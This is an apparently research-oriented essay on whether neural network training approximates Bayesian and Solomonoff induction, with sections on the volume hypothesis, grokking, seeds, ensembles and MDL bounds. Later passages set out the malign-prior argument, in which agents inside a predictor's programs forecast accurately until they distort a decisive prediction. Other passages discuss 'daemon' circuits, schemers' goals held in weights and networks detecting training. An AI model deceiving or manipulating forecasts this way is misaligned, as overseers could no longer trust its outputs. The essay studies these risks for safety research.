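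Mingard and colleagues explain both results by comparing a function's volume with its basin of attraction. A function's volume is the share of weight space that produces it, and its basin is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function has a billion times the volume of another, its basin is probably larger too. Random labels make the posterior much flatter, so other influences on training can outweigh the differences in volume. They say the argument works only when those differences are large.

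### Drawing random networks until one fits

Chiang and colleagues coined the term "volume hypothesis" for the idea that solutions that generalize well occupy more of weight space than solutions that don't. They tested it by guess and check, drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, and reported that the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by SGD. The method works only for tiny training sets. If a random network's guess at each label is like a coin flip, fitting 16 images takes about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 takes about four billion.

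Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to SGD runs that had in effect stopped early. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly from −1 to 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network labels every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and the weights hardly move. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check didn't improve, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU layer doesn't change the labels.

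In another test, they started SGD from random networks that already fitted all 16 images, and in almost every case further training improved accuracy on new images. SGD can keep changing a network that makes no training errors because its loss is still above zero. The usual loss for a two-way choice is log(1 + e^-m), where m measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. This is about 0.007 at m = 5 and 0.00005 at m = 10, but it never reaches zero. Without weight decay, a network that fits all its labels can always lower the loss by increasing its weights, so no finite weights minimise it.

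The comparison might change with more than sixteen images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended it to 600 images in ten classes. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, most of them in one large layer, and each weight could be only +1 or −1. Guess and check would not work at this scale, so the study used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a system's states at each energy.

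The algorithm takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination, but accepts a move to one that is k times as common with probability 1/k. If the estimates are right, the walk visits all combinations equally often, so the algorithm adjusts the estimates until the visits are even. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

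The table gives test accuracy for the basic network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. In the gradient descent column, each step uses the whole training set.

| Data | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
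| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all three architectures and both data sets, the advantage of training over random sampling was smaller at 600 images than at 30. But it grew between 300 and 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons, and at 600 images it was still between 5.4 and 13.5 percentage points. For the basic network trained on 600 MNIST images, random sampling made more than twice as many errors as gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues present the trend as reconciling Peleg and Hein's results with a study that supports the volume hypothesis on larger data sets. That is plausible, but the gap did not close in their experiments, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

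Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied larger data sets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They treated the weights as a physical system and estimated how much of weight space has each level of training and test performance. In the journal version (2026), they report that the most common kind of network at low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one task when the network was wide enough.

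There is also a theorem behind the expected trend. Buzaglo and colleagues, in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), bound the number of examples after which nearly all the fitting volume generalizes. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction δ of the fitting volume has an error rate of ε or more, provided that

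number of examples ≥ (ln(1/p) + 6 · ln(2/δ)) / ε

If p is 2^-300, ε is 5% and δ is 1%, about 4,800 examples are enough. Like Musat's guarantee for new data, the bound covers only examples from the same source as the training data, so it can't distinguish between the robot's two goals. Pakman and colleagues make the related criticism of the volume hypothesis that whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the test data. They therefore prefer to explain the results by simplicity bias.

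The hypothesis also doesn't require the solution that training finds to have a large volume of its own. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small regions with similar behaviour can together have more volume than one large region. For example, a thousand separate regions, each a hundredth the size of the large one, have ten times its volume in total.

### Noise and fair sampling

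One reason to expect SGD to sample from the posterior is that its random batches add noise to every step. In Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, a point moves downhill while random noise pushes it in all directions. If the noise has the right strength and the process runs long enough, the time the point spends in each region is proportional to the region's posterior probability.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave this way if its noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout weight space. Real SGD noise varies with both direction and location. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) solves part of this problem by tuning the learning rate and related settings, but it analyzes SGD that has already reached an optimum and is fluctuating around it. The analysis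 is therefore of little help in predicting which of several distant optima SGD will reach.

Limited training time is a greater obstacle. Training would have to move between separate solutions many times to visit them in proportion to their volume, but a run usually ends near the first good solution it reaches. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that even algorithms designed to sample a network's posterior are not guaranteed to do so across all of weight space, and proposes judging them on small regions instead.

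In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say that real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They show how the two differ even around a single minimum. Suppose the error rises steeply in one direction, with curvature 10, and gently in another, with curvature 0.1. With plenty of data, a Bayesian sample would be spread 10 times as widely in the gentle direction. Gradient descent multiplies the initial spread in each direction by e^(-curvature × time). If the spreads start equal, the gentle direction's is about 20,000 times as wide after one unit of time, and the ratio keeps growing.

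They find a weaker version more reasonable, in which the chance that training ends in a given basin is proportional to the basin's prior volume, even though training doesn't sample fairly within it. This is consistent with Belrose's criticism of counting arguments, since she objected to treating outcomes as equally likely, not to weighting networks by their initial distribution.

Scherlis and Belrose also estimated volumes for real networks by measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of drawing a near match from the initial distribution is one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. The true description length may be much lower, because the method underestimates volume when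 random directions miss those in which the weights can move farthest, as they tend to do. A 20-bit difference between two goals would be about one part in 60 million of this estimate.

### Grokking

The effect of stopping time is clearest in the network that learned addition modulo 113. Late in training, it switched from memorizing answers to computing them with angles. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

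In a 2023 experiment, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, with strong weight decay and all of the training pairs in every step. The network had memorized the training pairs by about step 1,400. It still did badly on the other pairs until about step 9,400, then improved, and by about step 14,000 it got nearly all of them right.

Nanda and colleagues found that the weights encoded each input number by its position on circles, using only five frequencies. For a frequency w and inputs a and b, the network combined the coordinates by a standard identity from trigonometry:

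cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. At any one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as highly, but the correct answer has a clear lead when the network adds up the scores from all five frequencies. This circuit developed gradually while the network still did badly on new pairs. Most of the late improvement came as weight decay removed the memorized answers, which needed larger weights for the same fit. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks in these experiments did not switch from memorizing answers to computing them.

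Stopping this run at step 2,000 would produce a lookup table, while stopping it at step 20,000 would produce a network that adds, even with identical architecture, data and initial weights. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so it can't match the network at both times.

As with the 992 stored sums, the universal prior strongly favours the program that adds over the table. The table takes about 26,000 bits, while a program for modular addition takes perhaps a few hundred. Yet the network relied on the table for thousands of training steps.

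*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* suggests why generalization is delayed. It compares training to cooling a molten material, which can crystallize if cooled slowly but freezes into disordered glass if cooled too quickly. In this account, ordinary optimizers lower the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a solution that doesn't generalize, although solutions that do generalize occupy more of weight space. An experimental optimizer called WanD, based on the Wang-Landau method, removed the delay without constraining the weights. It also found solutions with large weights that generalized, so generalization doesn't require small weights. If the account is right, the network prior favoured addition all along, but ordinary training took a long time to reach it.

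### Stopping at a compute budget

Developers of large language models usually decide in advance how much computation to use for a training run and stop when they have used it, typically while the loss is still falling. With the same computation, a larger model stopped before it converges is generally better than a smaller model trained until it stops improving.

A simplified formula shows the trade-off between model size and training length. Suppose a model with N weights, trained on D tokens of text, has a loss that exceeds the lowest achievable value by 1/√N + 1/√D, and that training takes N × D of compute, all in convenient units. With a compute budget of 10,000, a model with N = 100 and D = 100 has an excess loss of 0.20. A model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as much text, uses the same compute and has an excess loss of 0.25. Training the larger model with D = 400 would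 reduce its excess loss to 0.15, but that would take 40,000 of compute, and a model with N = 200 and D = 200 would reach about 0.14 with the same amount. Under this formula, the best use of any budget is to train a model large enough that more training would still improve it when the budget runs out. Developers often train smaller models for longer than such a calculation recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, but they still don't train them to a minimum.

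The functions that networks compute also become more complex as training continues. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume fell rapidly at first and then smoothly over the later checkpoints. They also compared an ordinary image network with one they trained by Goldstein and colleagues' method of rewarding mistakes. The second network ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger one until about step 30,000.

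Even if the prior strongly favours a learned goal with a short description, that goal still has to develop before the training budget runs out. A model could keep a collection of separate habits that earn reward, like the table of sums, because training ended before a simpler general objective replaced them. The objective it didn't learn could be a harmful one or the one the developers intended.

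### Different seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training is path-dependent if early differences caused by these choices persist in the final network. Path dependence doesn't by itself conflict with Bayesian sampling, as a small version of the delivery robot shows.

Suppose the robot gives each door a score, adding a if the door has a green light and b if it is the northernmost. In training, one door always has both features, and the robot learns to give it a score of 1, so a + b must equal 1. Because the two features always occur together, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b never changes. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot will choose the door with the green light when the features are on different doors. If the starting values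 are swapped, it will choose the northernmost door.

The outcome of each run depends entirely on its starting point, but the distribution of outcomes across runs matches the posterior exactly. If a and b come from the same bell curve centred on zero, their difference is independent of their sum, so learning that the sum is 1 gives a Bayesian no information about the difference. Both the posterior and a large set of training runs would give each goal a probability of one half, so nobody could predict from the prior which goal a particular robot will have.

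In deeper networks, training can amplify small differences as well as preserve them. Suppose the robot's scores are a = u² and b = v², and training adjusts u and v, both starting at 0.01. If the green light is twice as bright, so that it adds 2a to the score, u grows at twice the exponential rate of v. By the time the total reaches 1, the green light contributes about 99% of it. This happens because the network learns the brighter signal faster, and the change in brightness doesn't affect the length of either goal's description.

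The experiment by Mingard and colleagues also tests how much the random seed matters, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of its million runs. But the test images came from the same source as the training images. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues tested less familiar inputs. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a small new output layer, and saw the same examples in different orders. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

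This resembles the case of the two robots. The training data didn't determine whether a model should rely on word order or only on shared words, and the copies differed in this while performing almost identically on the usual test. BERT is old and small by current standards, so the size of the spread may not carry over to newer models. Still, consistent results on familiar inputs are weak evidence that different seeds would produce the same goal.

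### How large a difference has to be

If training follows the prior only loosely, how much of the prior's ranking remains depends on how far training can shift the odds between functions. In the experiment with correct labels, each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. If one function becomes ten times more probable and another ten times less, the odds between them change by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits. A function with a 20-bit lead would still be favored by about 10,000 to 1, but one with a 5-bit lead could fall behind.

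This margin is probably too optimistic for a large model. It comes from small networks that fitted clean labels, and the same method gave far worse agreement when a fifth of the labels were random. A million runs are also too few to estimate the probabilities of functions much rarer than one in a million (about 20 bits), so the experiment couldn't measure how accurately training follows the prior across larger gaps.

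Very large differences in description length can still support predictions in the right conditions. A network that stores thousands of unrelated answers needs a much longer description than one that computes them, and with enough training steps and weight decay, the computed solution did replace the stored one. Forecasting such a change requires an estimate of how long it takes, as well as the two description lengths. When two goals fit the same data and differ by only a few bits, such as "reach the green light" and "go north", the brightness of the lamp or the choice of random seed could easily matter more than the prior.

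## One trained network against a weighted mixture of programs

Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, each run would produce only one network. Solomonoff's guarantee of at most K(μ) bits of excess loss comes from an inequality about a sum over all hypotheses, so it applies to the mixture. A learner that starts from the same prior but predicts with a single hypothesis that fits the data can do far worse.

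### Twenty mistakes or a million

Suppose a learner has to predict each morning whether a bell will ring. It has 2^20 (1,048,576) hypotheses with equal prior weight. Under the true hypothesis, the bell rings every day forever. Under each of the others, the bell stops for good on a different day, from day 1 to day 1,048,575.

The learner could follow one hypothesis that fits everything so far and replace it only when it fails. If it starts with "silent from day 1", it is wrong on day 1, and if it then picks "silent from day 2", it is wrong again. In the worst case it makes 1,048,575 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates only one hypothesis.

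The learner could instead take a majority vote among all the hypotheses that still fit. Only one of them predicts silence on any given morning, so the vote is right every day except possibly the last, when the two remaining hypotheses tie. Other sets of 2^20 hypotheses can cause more mistakes, but never more than 20, as lecture notes from the University of British Columbia explain. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so 20 mistakes would leave only one. The argument assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly right.

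This method is called Halving, and *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) credits Littlestone (1988) with using it to prove mistake bounds. A straightforward version must check every surviving hypothesis in every round, which is feasible for a million hypotheses but not for all programs of up to 500 bits.

The million mistakes come from the learner's unlucky choices as much as from its use of a single hypothesis. If it instead picks a survivor at random, and a fraction f of the survivors are about to fail, it errs with probability f, and the number of survivors then shrinks by a factor of 1 − f. Since f is never more than ln(1/(1 − f)), the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(2^20), or about 13.9. A random draw from the posterior is therefore nearly as good as the vote, provided the learner draws again after each failure. A deployed network with fixed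 weights doesn't draw again, so if it is wrong about one kind of building, it will be wrong every time it enters one.

According to University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, this difference disappears in the usual offline setting, where training and test examples come from the same source and every learner that fits the training data gets the same guarantee. With 2^20 hypotheses and 10,000 random examples, the standard bound guarantees, with 99% probability, that any hypothesis that fits the examples has an error rate below 0.2%. A single network is therefore at no great disadvantage on familiar inputs. The difference matters for inputs that training didn't cover, such as a building whose green door faces south.

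### Bounds for forecasts with probabilities

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, make the same comparison for hypotheses that give probabilities. Their single-hypothesis learner uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Like the ideal compressor in Marty and colleagues' theory, it chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the hypothesis and the data. If description lengths come from the prior, this is also the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Poland and Hutter regard training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting as roughly a search for this hypothesis, although some penalties have a different justification.

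The error is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible next symbol, summed over all symbols and time steps. In the table, w is the prior weight of the true source.

| Predictor | Limit on expected total error | If w = 2^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all hypotheses | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, which finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol | 1/w + ln(1/w) | About 1.05 million |
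| Static MDL, which finds one hypothesis and predicts with it | 21/w | About 22 million |

Static MDL, which predicts with the single program it currently rates best, is the closest to a trained network. For a source with a 500-bit description, the upper bound on total prediction error is about 347 for the mixture and 7 × 10^151 for static MDL.

The bounds hold if the set of hypotheses is countable, each hypothesis has positive weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and the true source is one of the hypotheses. The data don't have to be independent draws. Poland and Hutter cite a result by Grünwald and Langford that MDL can fail dramatically when the true source is not among the hypotheses, and they say that the mixture also needs the true source to be included. The universal prior meets this condition whenever the source is computable, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent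 the true source.

The bell example shows that the huge limits are not just an artefact of the proof. Poland and Hutter use an equivalent example. On nearly every morning, at least one survivor predicts ringing and another predicts silence, and both have the same weight. Dynamic MDL therefore gives each outcome a probability of one half on those mornings, and its total squared error exceeds 500,000. With k survivors left, the mixture gives silence a probability of only 1/k. Over the million days, its total squared error is about 1.3 and its log loss is exactly 20 bits.

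Static MDL can do even worse under log loss. Suppose a coin is fair, and the two hypotheses are "fair" and "always tails", with equal weights. If the first toss is tails, static MDL selects "always tails", which gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected loss on the next toss is infinite. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/6, so its loss is about 2.6 bits if the next toss is heads.

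These are worst cases, and Poland and Hutter say that bounds this large have little practical relevance. In another of their examples, the hypotheses are coins with slightly different biases. MDL's total error is again very large, but the error per toss falls roughly as 1/n over n tosses, which they consider tolerable. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* examines which classes of hypotheses allow MDL to do about as well as the mixture. The bounds mean that we can't apply the mixture's guarantee to a single network, but they don't imply that a trained network will make millions of mistakes.

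An MDL learner can also predict well forever without finding the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis, with prior weight 1/8, says that every symbol is 0. A second hypothesis, with prior weight 7/8, assigns probability 2^-t to a 1 at step t. Each hypothesis is scored by its prior weight times the probability it assigns to the data so far. The second hypothesis assigns a probability of about 0.29 to an endless run of zeros, so its score never falls below about 0.25, while the true hypothesis's score stays at 0.125. MDL therefore always selects the second hypothesis, although the two soon make almost identical predictions.

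### When the surviving goals disagree

Suppose that after training, the posterior assigns a probability of 2/3 to the goal of reaching the green light and 1/3 to the goal of going north. In a building where these goals lead to different doors, a mixture that forecasts which door the developers want assigns 2/3 to the green door and 1/3 to the northern one. If the developers wanted the northern door, the forecast's log loss is log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the posterior then shifts entirely to going north. A single network with the green-light goal goes to the green door in every such building until someone retrains it.

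The robot has to deliver the parcel to one door, even if the mixture gives that door a probability of only two thirds. If it follows the majority and the intended goal has only 2^-20 of the posterior weight, it could make 20 mistakes, and the first might be the serious one. For safety, the mixture's main advantage is that comparing its hypotheses can reveal a disagreement before the robot moves.

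Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a learner that keeps a set of probable models, acts only when they agree, and otherwise asks a human. If the intended model is in the set, the learner never does anything that this model would not do. In a simple version with 1,000 deterministic models, each answer rules out at least one, so the learner asks at most 999 questions.

The computation required depends on how improbable the intended model is. At most 2^20 models can each have a posterior weight of 2^-20 or more, so including an intended model with that weight could require running about a million models for every decision. Some researchers think that hypotheses containing agents with their own aims could outweigh the intended model by a factor of 2^100 or more, which would make the method unworkable.

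### Ensembles of networks

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can supply such a set of models. Some argue that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian learning with some rich prior, so SGD is not sharply distinct from a Bayesian learner. Others see SGD as something like a search for the MAP estimate, which gives only the single most probable model.

One remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random initial weights, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Sceptics argue that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that larger networks vary even less.

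If each of ten robots is equally likely to follow the light or go north, all ten agree in one ensemble in 512. But if a brighter lamp makes 99% of training runs produce a robot that follows the light, all ten follow it in about 90% of ensembles. Their agreement then results from the lamp's brightness and is no evidence that the developers wanted the green door.

An ensemble can detect an ambiguity only if different runs resolve it differently. In the experiments described earlier, a hundred copies of BERT differed greatly on sentences with subject and object swapped, so an ensemble would have revealed that ambiguity. By contrast, 90% of a million small networks trained on digits learned one of just a few tens of functions.

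The ensemble also has to combine its members' outputs. Young and Witbrock suggest that averaging the weights of networks that each emulate one Turing machine might produce a single network that emulates a mixture of the machines. They acknowledge that all the machines would then have to keep their states in the same neurons. Averaging weights can also change a score that the networks agree on. In the earlier robot whose score for the green light is u², the settings u = 1 and u = −1 both give a score of 1, but their average, u = 0, gives a score of 0.

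Another suggestion is to train one network to do the hedging itself. Developers would draw artificial environments from a simplicity prior and reward the network for making predictions when it can be confident and abstaining otherwise. Supporters say that if the real world resembles a draw from the same prior, the network cannot distinguish deployment from training. Critics doubt that a network trained only on artificial data would be useful. They say that once it has access to internet text, it can probably detect whether it is still in training.

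### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of this idea, without the option to abstain, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They tried to get networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor by training them on the outputs of random programs.

For each training sequence, a computer generates a random program and runs it, and the network learns to predict each output symbol from the symbols before it. The network's input doesn't include the program, which changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer from the beginning of each sequence what is probably producing it.

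In this setting, log loss favors a network that spreads probability across the plausible continuations. Suppose many programs print the same first ten symbols, after which two thirds of the sequences continue with 0 and one third with 1. A network that gives 0 a probability of 2/3 loses 0.92 bits on average, while one that gives it 99% loses 2.22 bits. A Bayesian mixture would make the best forecast, 2/3. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that with enough data, a network achieves the lowest loss by reproducing a bounded version of Solomonoff's mixture. The proof assumes that the network can represent this mixture and that training finds it, assumptions they call unrealistic.

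"Learning Universal Predictors" generates its training data with random programs in BrainPhoque, a variant of Brainfuck with seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The paper also changes the sampling probabilities to make interesting programs 137 times as common. It proves that, under mild conditions, this gives the same mixture as ordinary sampling on some other universal machine, so choosing the training data includes choosing a reference machine.

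The experiments covered five kinds of network: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more durable memory), recurrent networks with a stack, recurrent networks with a tape, and transformers. Each kind came in three sizes and was trained from three random seeds. Each training run used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss. They took the program that had produced each sequence, removed redundant instructions and calculated the prior probability of the shortened program. Every kind of network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better. But the limit is loose, because a much shorter program might print the same sequence, and the real mixture also adds the probabilities of all the other programs that print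 it. The networks therefore learned a lot about these sequences, but the comparison doesn't show how close they came to Solomonoff's predictor.

A second data set allowed a stricter test. In a variable-order Markov source, the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, according to a tree-shaped rule. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture over these trees. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched its performance. In the sequence that Grau-Moya and colleagues plot, the transformer's forecasts almost coincide with the algorithm's.

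This is good evidence that one fixed set of weights can behave like a mixture over explanations of its input. But the trees are much simpler than arbitrary programs. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, training on random programs gave transformers only a small gain in accuracy. The transformers' failure on longer sequences, mentioned earlier, came at 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. An exact mixture doesn't break down this way with more data, so the networks had learned to approximate one only for sequences of lengths seen in training.

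Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) examines what such a claim would require. It shows that attention computes a posterior mean under certain probabilistic assumptions. Under those assumptions, the attention weights are the probabilities of different sources of information, and the output is the weighted average of what those sources provide.

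Chedid adds that a model can compute an accurate average and still predict inaccurately. For example, suppose one source provides −1, another provides +1, and they are equally likely to be correct. The average is 0, the same as if a third source had provided 0 with certainty. If the next word depends on which source is correct, the average has lost the information needed to predict it. Chedid therefore splits a model's excess log loss into information lost in its internal representation and errors in how the last stage uses the information that remains. Either can keep a transformer from predicting like a mixture, even if its attention weights are correct posterior probabilities.

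In the universal class that Poland and Hutter study, the mixture of hypotheses is itself one of the hypotheses. A learner that selects a single hypothesis could therefore select one that combines the predictions of many others.

### Goals in the weights and goals in the context

Young and Witbrock distinguish two ways a transformer might approximate Solomonoff induction. During training, the hypotheses are settings of the weights and the evidence is the training data. When the trained model processes a text, its weights are fixed, the hypotheses are explanations of that text, and the evidence is the text. They ask how closely training resembles choosing a universal machine that has short codes for the patterns in its training data. The weights would then correspond to the reference machine, and explanations of the current text to programs.

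If training selects a single hypothesis about what to pursue, the learned goal is in the weights. The robot takes it into every building, and only further training can remove it. The argument about learned goals mostly concerns goals of this kind. A schemer's goal would probably have to be in the weights, since it has to last beyond any one text.

If the network instead acts as a mixture over explanations of its context, the context helps to determine which goal it pursues. Suppose the initial odds encoded in the weights are 1,000 to 1 for following the light over going north, and the prompt describes earlier deliveries in buildings where the two goals lead to different doors. If each delivery to the northern door is nine times as probable under the goal of going north, three such deliveries reduce the odds to about 1.4 to 1, and a fourth makes going north the more probable goal. The same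 network can therefore follow the light after one prompt and go north after another. Its weights would contain both the initial odds and the procedure for updating them.

But a network learns to hedge between explanations only if its training data include cases where they disagree. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks saw many sequences that began alike and continued differently, so badly calibrated forecasts raised their loss. The robot's two goals always led to the same door in training, so networks with the same training loss could make different forecasts in a new building where the goals lead to different doors. One network might split its forecast 50–50 between the goals, another might give probability 1 to the robot following the light, and a third might give probability 1 to it going north. Whether the network hedges between these goals is therefore not determined by the data, and depends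 on the architecture, the initial weights and the path of training.

A network can also average over hypotheses about facts while having a single fixed goal. The robot might give a 70% probability to a corridor being blocked, revise that estimate as it reads new reports, and head for the green light whatever it concludes. So evidence that a model averages over explanations of its context is not evidence that it averages over goals.

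It also matters whether training rewards predictions or actions. Suppose the developers reward the robot for choosing the right door and, given the evidence in the prompt, the green door is right two thirds of the time. A robot that chooses doors in proportion to these probabilities is right 5/9 of the time (about 56%), while one that always takes the green door is right 67% of the time. Reward training therefore favours always choosing the likelier door, whereas prediction training favours giving each door its correct probability. A language model trained both ways might first learn to infer many possible goals from context, and the rewards might then fix one of them in its weights.

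## Whether minimal circuits and trained networks inherit a malign prior

Solomonoff's guarantee limits the mixture's total loss, but it doesn't determine when that loss occurs or which programs carry most of the weight. Some of those programs might contain intelligent agents who predict accurately until a decision comes up that they want to influence. A prior is malign if such programs have a large share of its weight. Paul Christiano described this possibility in his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) added examples and rough numbers.

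### Universes inside short programs

The argument assumes that someone updates the universal prior on a camera recording and uses the resulting forecasts to make important decisions. It then proceeds in seven steps.

1. Some very short programs run whole universes with simple laws. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. This step needs a universal hypothesis space, since a narrower one might contain no such programs.
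2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and spreads. This step needs unlimited computation. It also needs a prior that counts length alone, so that the program loses no weight for its running time.
3. The inhabitants discover the laws of their universe. They realize that a short program could produce it, and that their actions might therefore affect forecasts made with the universal prior.
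4. They work out where a short program would probably read its output, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, and take control of those places.
5. They simulate other civilizations, find the ones that use the prior for important decisions, and write out the data that those civilizations will observe. This again needs unlimited computation.
6. Their program therefore predicts the camera well. If it is also shorter than the other programs that predict equally well, it gets most of the posterior weight. This step needs weight by length alone.
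7. When a decision matters to the inhabitants, they change the prediction.

Predicting a camera directly also takes a long program, though it seems less roundabout than simulating another universe. The program has to specify the laws of our universe and then pick out the camera. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second of its history takes about 330 bits.

Xu guesses that the agents' program could need as little as 16 bytes, or 128 bits: 6 bytes for the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the output channel. If one civilization in 1,000 carries out the plan, that adds 10 bits, and if it divides its effort among a trillion important decisions, that adds another 40. The total is 178 bits, about 150 fewer than the camera's coordinates alone require. The program needs no instructions for finding important decisions or identifying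 the reference machine, because the inhabitants work these out themselves. Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update.

These numbers are very uncertain. Xu's range for the agents' universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes, and at 1,000 bytes the direct program could easily be shorter.

### Objections to the original argument

Xu argues that a program can predict well and later start to mislead without extra code for the switch, because it contains the laws of a universe whose inhabitants decide when to mislead. This answers the objection that such a program would need the extra code and would therefore be longer than an honest predictor.

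Step 4 is more vulnerable. One critic of Christiano's essay points out that the inhabitants can't observe the program's output, so they have no evidence about which of their actions affect it. Suppose their universe runs on a small machine that can be in 80 different situations, and in each one it writes a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are 3^80 possible output rules, so a blind guess has about a 2^-127 chance of being right, which would use up most of the 150-bit lead.

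Christiano replies that the inhabitants can send their message through many channels at once and concentrate on the simplest ones. They control only a tiny fraction of the possible output rules, but the fraction that happens to read one particular camera is also tiny. The critic answers that the inhabitants would be acting on wild guesses at every stage, and that sensible agents don't pursue their goals that way. Neither side can calculate the odds.

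John Wentworth bases another objection on Solomonoff's guarantee. No computable predictor does better than the mixture in the long run, so agents who keep distorting the forecasts keep losing weight. He concludes that the problem must disappear if the predictor sees enough data before anyone relies on it, though nobody can compute how much is enough. But a single distorted forecast may be all the agents want, and they lose weight for it only after the decision it influences. If they give the true outcome a probability of one in a billion, the loss is about 30 bits, well within a guarantee of 500 bits.

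The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), objects that the universal prior is uncomputable. Agents inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could search for civilizations that use it. A commenter replied that people often understand a process well enough to influence it without being able to run it. This is true of many processes, but the malign-prior argument works only if it is also true of a process that nobody can compute.

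The agents might also want different things and cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that a program's prior weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple universe could dominate any given decision. Someone worried about this could choose the reference machine using detailed historical data, because agents who can't predict the machine can't tailor their efforts to it.

Some researchers now take the argument more seriously than they used to. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth points out that Solomonoff's theory doesn't treat the predictor as a computer inside the world it predicts. He thinks this mistake could make the predictor vulnerable to manipulation, though he still has many reservations. A commenter noted that any real system would use an approximation of Solomonoff's method, which may not have the same flaw.

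### The smallest circuit for a task

Christiano attributes the problem in Solomonoff induction to "too much compute," so in *Open question* (2018) he asked whether selecting for efficiency would remove it. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon," by which he meant an agent that predicts well for its own reasons and may later stop.

His intuition was that the smallest circuit for a task can't be malign. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 gates that make predictions and 500 that work out whether predicting well serves its goals. During selection the answer is always yes, so we could replace the 500 gates with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit with the same performance. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest.

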